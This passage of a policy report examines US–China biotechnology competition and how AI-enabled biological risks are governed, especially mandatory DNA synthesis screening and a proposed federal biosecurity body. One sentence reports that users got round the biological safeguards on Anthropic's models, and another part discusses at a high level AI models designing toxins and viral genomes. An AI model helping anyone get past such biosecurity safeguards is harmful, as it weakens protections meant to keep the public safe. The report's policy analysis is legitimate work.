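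Upfront payments are better evidence, because the buyer loses the money if the drug fails. NSCEB staff reported that Chinese companies won 5% of the deals with at least $50 million upfront in 2022, and 42% in the first quarter of 2025. That is a large increase, but a single quarter is a short period to judge by, and the staff went too far in calling it a rise "from near irrelevance to dominance". Chinese deals made up 21% of the industry's total deal value in 2025 through November, up from 9% in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite geopolitical pressures, China biotech deals remain at pace*.

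### Patents, trials and new drugs

Rozo's patent evidence is weaker. In 2024 she reported that China had overtaken the United States in international patent applications in 2019, with 22% of the total, and had applied for patents on farming uses of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. She added that patent numbers do not necessarily show "tangible advancements", and that poor soil, water shortages and old-fashioned farming were holding China back. In 2025 she repeated the patent claim to Congress without either caveat. The 22% also covers inventions of every kind, so it is little evidence of China's progress in biotechnology.

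China is also ahead in clinical trials, with more than 7,100 listed in 2024 against about 6,000 for the United States, according to NSCEB staff. The United States still led in new drugs that year, with 1,440 to China's roughly 1,250, according to *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. These must be mostly drugs in development, since regulators approve far fewer. ITIF thinks China could take the lead within a decade.

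These are all counts, which can mislead. Senz and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Wrong Lens* that extreme competition among Chinese companies has produced speed and volume, but also a lot of duplication and uneven innovation. If ten companies test similar cancer drugs, the count rises by ten, though patients may gain only one useful treatment. But Senz and Zhu also think Europeans pay too much attention to China's drugs and too little to its plans for making industrial products with biology, which is close to Rozo's worry.

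### Who controls the medicine?

Rozo told the senators that people often raise with her the point that patients everywhere could benefit if China invents a cure for a cancer. She called this a fair question, but replied that it matters who controls the medicine and whether Americans can rely on them in a crisis. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals, so she asked why anyone would assume it would keep supplying medicines during a conflict.

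For older drugs this is a serious concern. In 2008 American factories made nearly all of US patients' amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. Today 92% of its key ingredients come from China, according to Bollyky. ITIF's *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging Regarding Foreign Ownership and Control* (2026) cites a Brookings Institution estimate that at least a quarter of US drug volume involves Chinese active ingredients. In a recent precedent reported by Bollyky, China imposed export controls on goods bound for Japan, including some used to make drugs, after the Japanese prime minister made remarks about Taiwan.

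New drugs are different because a licence usually gives the foreign buyer some or all of the rights to manufacture the drug as well as sell it. If an American company makes a licensed drug in its own factories, China can't easily cut off the supply. The deals Rozo cites are therefore good evidence of Chinese innovation but not of dependence on Chinese supplies, and licensing may even be a way to avoid that dependence.

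Bollyky's argument about lost capacity is stronger here. He accepts that Chinese drugs may significantly benefit American patients, but thinks the United States could lose the laboratories, trial sites and skills it would need in the next pandemic. He cites an industry survey in which 79% of companies used Chinese contractors for research or manufacturing. Companies can't quickly replace the experience those contractors have.

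China also depends on the United States. The commission cites an estimate that up to 80% of China's life science research relies on US biological datasets. When the United States restricted access to some of them, China began building its own, so American limits may be helping China become self-sufficient. Others have warned for years about the harm separation would do. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) argues that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, especially between these two countries.

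American start-ups could also suffer. Some investors now set up companies around drugs licensed from China, and Valencia counted nine such deals in 2025. Wu (2026) reports in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* that investors and executives at the industry's annual convention in June 2026 feared blanket bans on Chinese deals would hold back American entrepreneurs.

### What Washington has done

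Congress failed to agree in 2024 on whether to ban federal contracts with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, according to Axios' *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns* (2025). It later passed a ban in the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The law bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from hiring contractors that use them for government work. Early drafts named BGI and four other companies. The final version instead covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes BGI, and lets the White House budget office add others. A drug company can still use a listed supplier for work that involves no federal money.

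The administration proposed further limits in October 2026. The Treasury would screen or ban some American investments in Chinese biotechnology but exempt licensing deals, according to Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*. So neither measure would stop the kind of deal Rozo used to show that China was surpassing the United States.

A House committee on China wants to go further. It made twelve recommendations in a November 2026 report on medicines, summarised in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026). It wants the FDA to restrict its use of Chinese trial data and reject any from military hospitals or from Xinjiang, where China has repressed the Uyghur minority. Such data is difficult to check. Bollyky cites a study that found only 20 of 2,732 FDA trial inspections between 2016 and mid-2023 took place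 in China. But in June, BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) found little support for the committee's concerns about patients' consent, and noted that the ethical problems were not unique to China.

Jason Kelly, Rozo's former co-leader on the commission, endorsed the report and called for quick action to protect American "frontier bio labs", a description that would fit his own company (Select Committee on the CCP, *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations*, 2026).

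On 11 June 2026 NSCEB (2026) announced a comparison of what the two governments had done in five areas that its own plan had covered. The main findings, from NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China*, were these:

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | None yet; a bill since April 2025 | A priority for 20 years, renewed in the 2026 five-year plan |
| Regulation | Bills in September 2025 to speed up products | Faster drug trials since reforms in the 2010s |
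| Infrastructure | $400 million for shared plants in fiscal years 2023 and 2024; three planned, none open | A 2025 scheme with 43 companies to build pilot plants |
| Investment | A bill for a public fund in December 2025 | About 1,800 guidance funds by 2021; a new national fund in 2025 |
| Data | Two bills in March 2026 | A national gene bank since 2016; plans for a national data system |

The commission concluded that China was "actively running the NSCEB's playbook", but the dates don't support this very well. China reformed its drug trials, set up most of its guidance funds and opened its gene bank years before the commission published a plan, so if either borrowed ideas from the other, it was probably the commission. The table also compares unlike things, because some of the Chinese entries are intentions in a five-year plan, while the American bills are counted as unfinished. Even so,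 the American column lists very little that was operating by June 2026.

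## What dangers does Rozo see in combining AI with biology, and how would they be governed?

Rozo thinks the data and AI tools that help scientists design medicines could also help someone design a biological weapon. She told ChinaTalk that a large stock of genetic information could bring commercial success but could also lead to weapons that are hard to detect or respond to. Her main proposal is to put a single federal body in charge of biosafety and biosecurity, and her main example of its work is checking orders for synthetic DNA.

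### How close is the danger?

Jordan Schneider asked Rozo whether someone could use his DNA to make a drug that would kill only him. She said it was theoretically possible, but that the tools were still at an early stage. She ranked small molecules as the easiest thing for AI to design, followed by proteins, then viruses and larger organisms.

The National Academies' 2025 study ranks the risks similarly. It found that AI tools could already design simple structures such as single molecules, including toxins, but that no tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because nobody had the data to train one. It also noted that someone would still have to make and test any design, which takes laboratory skill and equipment.

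AI design of small molecules, proteins and viruses has advanced since Rozo spoke in early 2024. A small molecule found with AI is now in the last phase of trials, and AI-designed gene editors, which are proteins, have worked in human cells. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. When they made the designs in the laboratory, some of them worked.

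Discussing the Evo work in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability. That is fair for very simple viruses, but there is less sign of progress on larger organisms. The team worked with bacteriophages, which are among the smallest and best understood viruses, and started from a known one. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect people out of the training data.

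In her February 2024 testimony, Rozo also worried that an adversary with access to American agricultural data could develop a disease aimed at US crops or livestock. Her other worry was that governments could misread each other's research, since much of biology has both civilian and military uses. One country might mistake another's vaccine research for weapons work and start its own. Rozo thought governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on what civilian research looks like, much as they have developed norms for cyberspace.

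She also wanted better intelligence on Chinese biotechnology, which might prevent some mistakes. The commission's plan to slow China down could cause more of them if it reduces contact between scientists, who are often best placed to say what a rival's experiment is for.

### Why the commission thought the rules were failing

*Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, section 4.4 of NSCEB's final report, calls the government's existing tools "blunt and reactive". One is the moratorium, which stops a whole line of research because officials have no better way to control it. Another is the list of known hazards, such as the named pathogens and toxins regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program. Lists work well for known hazards but less well for new ones.

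The commissioners did not want the government to respond as slowly to biotechnology's "ChatGPT moment" as it had to AI's. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. The government took a year to set up its AI Safety Institute, and the commissioners thought this delay had lowered confidence in its ability to oversee powerful technology.

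This supports their complaint about slow government better than their complaint about moratoriums, because AI developers did not pause. Their other example is the pause that genetic engineers called on their own work in the 1970s. That pause gave scientists and officials time to agree on safety rules, so it is weak evidence against moratoriums.

The commissioners also complained that too many agencies share responsibility and that rules age quickly. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FBI and White House offices each handle part of the policy on gene synthesis. Many of the agencies involved see biosecurity as peripheral to their main work. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening and ten years to modernise its oversight of research that others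 could misuse.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) similarly traces American screening to "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private companies since 2002.

The commissioners also said that the government doesn't routinely evaluate its rules, and so doesn't know how much they improve safety or hinder innovation. If that is right, the commissioners didn't know either, and their claim that the system places an "undue burden" on researchers presumably rests on what researchers told them.

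### The body the commission proposed

In recommendation 4.4A the commissioners asked Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology. They offered a new body as "one solution", and thought the Commerce Department was the logical place for it. It would have five duties:

1. Find new risks and gaps in oversight, through its own tests, a whistleblower channel and a system for reporting mistakes without blame.
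2. Pay for research on safety and security, including AI that can judge how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is.
3. Standardise good practice across funding agencies and help train the people who apply it.
4. Take over existing rules, starting with the select agent programme and gene synthesis screening, and license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.
5. Work with other countries on standards and share technical advances.

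Rozo explained the idea three weeks later at a Brookings Institution event, recorded in Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025). She called the body "Biostar" and said the commission wanted it to have $1 billion over five years.

She used gene synthesis as her example because it turns a digital design into physical DNA. Researchers usually order the DNA from a company, and she considered this a good place for a security check because "the design by itself can't cause harm, but the physical thing could".

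DNA companies mostly screen orders by comparing them with sequences already known to be dangerous. Rozo said AI could now design something that works like a known hazard but has a completely different sequence. To catch it, a company would have to predict what a sequence does, and she admitted that "we don't really know how to do that yet". The moderator, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua of the research organisation RAND, added that companies often can't tell what the sequences in their orders do. Rozo thought the government had to pay for research into predicting this because no company had enough reason to do it alone.

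### What has happened since

When Rozo spoke, no law required suppliers to screen their orders, but a 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that attested to doing so. Five days after her talk, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

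The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening systems that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

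At Brookings, Rozo had raised five questions about the old framework and said how Biostar would answer them. The new policy settles some of them without creating Biostar.

| Rozo's question | Her answer in April 2025 | With Biostar | Under the November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | Many agencies, none with this as its main job | Biostar | NIST for standards and testing; the FBI and others receive reports |
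| Does screening keep up with AI designs? | No, it covers only known hazards | Research on predicting what a sequence does | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm for identifying dangerous sequences |
| Can anyone test it? | Not well | Controlled test orders to companies | NIST tests screening systems and suppliers |
| Who is liable if something goes wrong? | Unclear | An independent board looks into incidents | Penalties for breaking the rules, tied to federal funding |
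| How do the rules stay current? | A new policy or law each time | Regular updates | Review at least every four years |

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so much of the work has gone where the commission wanted it. But the policy gives NIST these duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, includes comments from Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. He called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

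The policy's larger gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Congress could close it with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). This would define a legal duty that the commission left vague, since the commissioners wanted their new body to enforce screening but did not specify the penalties.

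ARI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites the commission's final report among the policy plans that include gene synthesis screening (ARI, 2026). Rozo doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the bill. She did not mention it, or misuse of any kind, when she testified to the Senate subcommittee six months after Cotton introduced the bill.

By mid-November neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to merge the bills and try to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The commission will have closed by then.

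### Is screening enough?

Four organisations told the commission in April 2024 that it was not. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, NTI's biology programme and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Attal-Juncqua, who later interviewed Rozo at Brookings, was one of the four authors. The response covered the interim report and a staff paper on AI, and came a year before the final report.

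They called screening critical and wanted it to be compulsory for everyone, but they also wanted safeguards that apply before anyone orders DNA. Developers of highly capable AI models would have to test them for pandemic-level risks before release and fix any they found. Possible fixes included limiting the training data and keeping dangerous results out of public view. At a minimum, the tests would check whether a model could make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses no longer in circulation, or to create new ones that could start a pandemic. The four authors wanted the government to keep studying other serious risks, but thought that starting with this narrow set would leave most AI work in biology unaffected.

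They also objected to basing the rules on competition with China. The government should study its rivals, they wrote, but oversight should mainly protect the public. They wanted customer checks and experiment records in place before any national network of cloud labs, or at least alongside it, because such a network would turn AI designs into physical experiments.

The final report adopted some of what they wanted. The commissioners wanted the new body to enforce screening and to study AI that can assess new sequences, but recommendation 4.4A does not require tests of AI models. Rozo's argument about the physical step is the best defence of this choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that many AI designs may not work, so rules on models could restrict a lot of harmless research.

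Rozo's defence is weakest against the designs that AI makes possible. The check at the physical step may fail if a company can't recognise a dangerous new sequence, and Rozo said nobody had solved this problem. Tests on AI models would provide a second chance to prevent harm, so using both checks seems better than using one, even though the tests would not be reliable either. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got round the biological safeguards on its models. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not say they meant any harm.

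Washington has so far stayed close to Rozo's position. The November policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on AI developers. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk experiments. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that some research was "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That resembles the blunt approach the commissioners disliked. But the policy covers purely computational work only if it involves a country or organisation of concern, so, like the November policy, it applies mostly when someone plans to make something physical.

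The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among 69 AI and national security leaders who urged Congress in June 2026 to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory, according to the commission's newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Compulsory screening would burden AI companies very little, because the duties would fall on others. But Anthropic also proposed that month that developers be required to test their own models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency, which is close to what the critics had requested two years earlier.

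It is unclear what Rozo thinks of such tests. Speaking with ChinaTalk, she mentioned ChatGPT only as a comparison for a breakthrough in biology. In her April 2025 House testimony, she praised "AI foundation models" for predicting protein structures and designing drugs, and did not discuss misuse. She did not say in either place, or in her 2024 and 2026 testimony, whether a general-purpose chatbot could help an untrained person cause harm, or whether its developer should have to check. Her warnings are about tools that design biological parts. NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* treats these tools as the greater danger, but also warns that chatbots make misuse easier for untrained people.

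Others think both approaches leave out too much. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), covers AI models, biological data and DNA screening under prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

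### Money, and who should do the policing

NTI also wants Congress to reserve at least 1 to 2% of federal biotechnology investment for biosafety and biosecurity. It applies this to the commission's $15 billion plan:

- 1% of $15 billion = $150 million over five years
- 2% of $15 billion = $300 million over five years
- Rozo's figure for Biostar = $1 billion over five years, equal to about 6.7% of $15 billion

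Rozo therefore asked for more than three times NTI's upper figure, although the billion she asked for would also have to pay for inspections and enforcement. NTI supports the commission's proposed body, so the two mostly agree. The advantage of a fixed share is that security spending would grow with the rest of the budget, even if Congress never created Biostar.

A harder problem is that Biostar's job of promoting the industry could conflict with its job of policing it. The commissioners chose the Commerce Department partly for its "culture of promoting innovation and economic development", and Rozo said Biostar would turn a compliance burden into "an economic driver". Yet in her 2024 testimony she had reported farm groups' concern that China's government, once it owned the seed company Syngenta, would both approve and market genetically engineered crops. Biostar would own no companies, so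 its conflict would be milder, but it could still be reluctant to impose a rule that hurt the industry it was supposed to help.

This risk seems real. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the main problems for screening policy. Large DNA companies already screen and want their competitors to be required to do the same. That makes them useful allies, but also gives them a reason to favour rules that suit their own systems. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who spoke just before Rozo at Brookings, was working on a bill to have an independent board review risky research, with strict limits on its members' outside interests.

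Rozo wanted a board to investigate biological incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. That example also supports an independent authority, because Congress took the safety board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. The commissioners cited a proposal for such an authority in a footnote, but still preferred the Commerce Department.

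They had a practical reason, since NIST already knows how to write standards and test equipment. Letting NIST do the testing while another agency punishes violations would keep that expertise and reduce the conflict. The November policy does roughly this for federally funded research, because the main penalty is the loss of federal money, most of which comes from other departments. S. 3741 would instead have the Commerce Secretary impose screening on the industry that the department also promotes.
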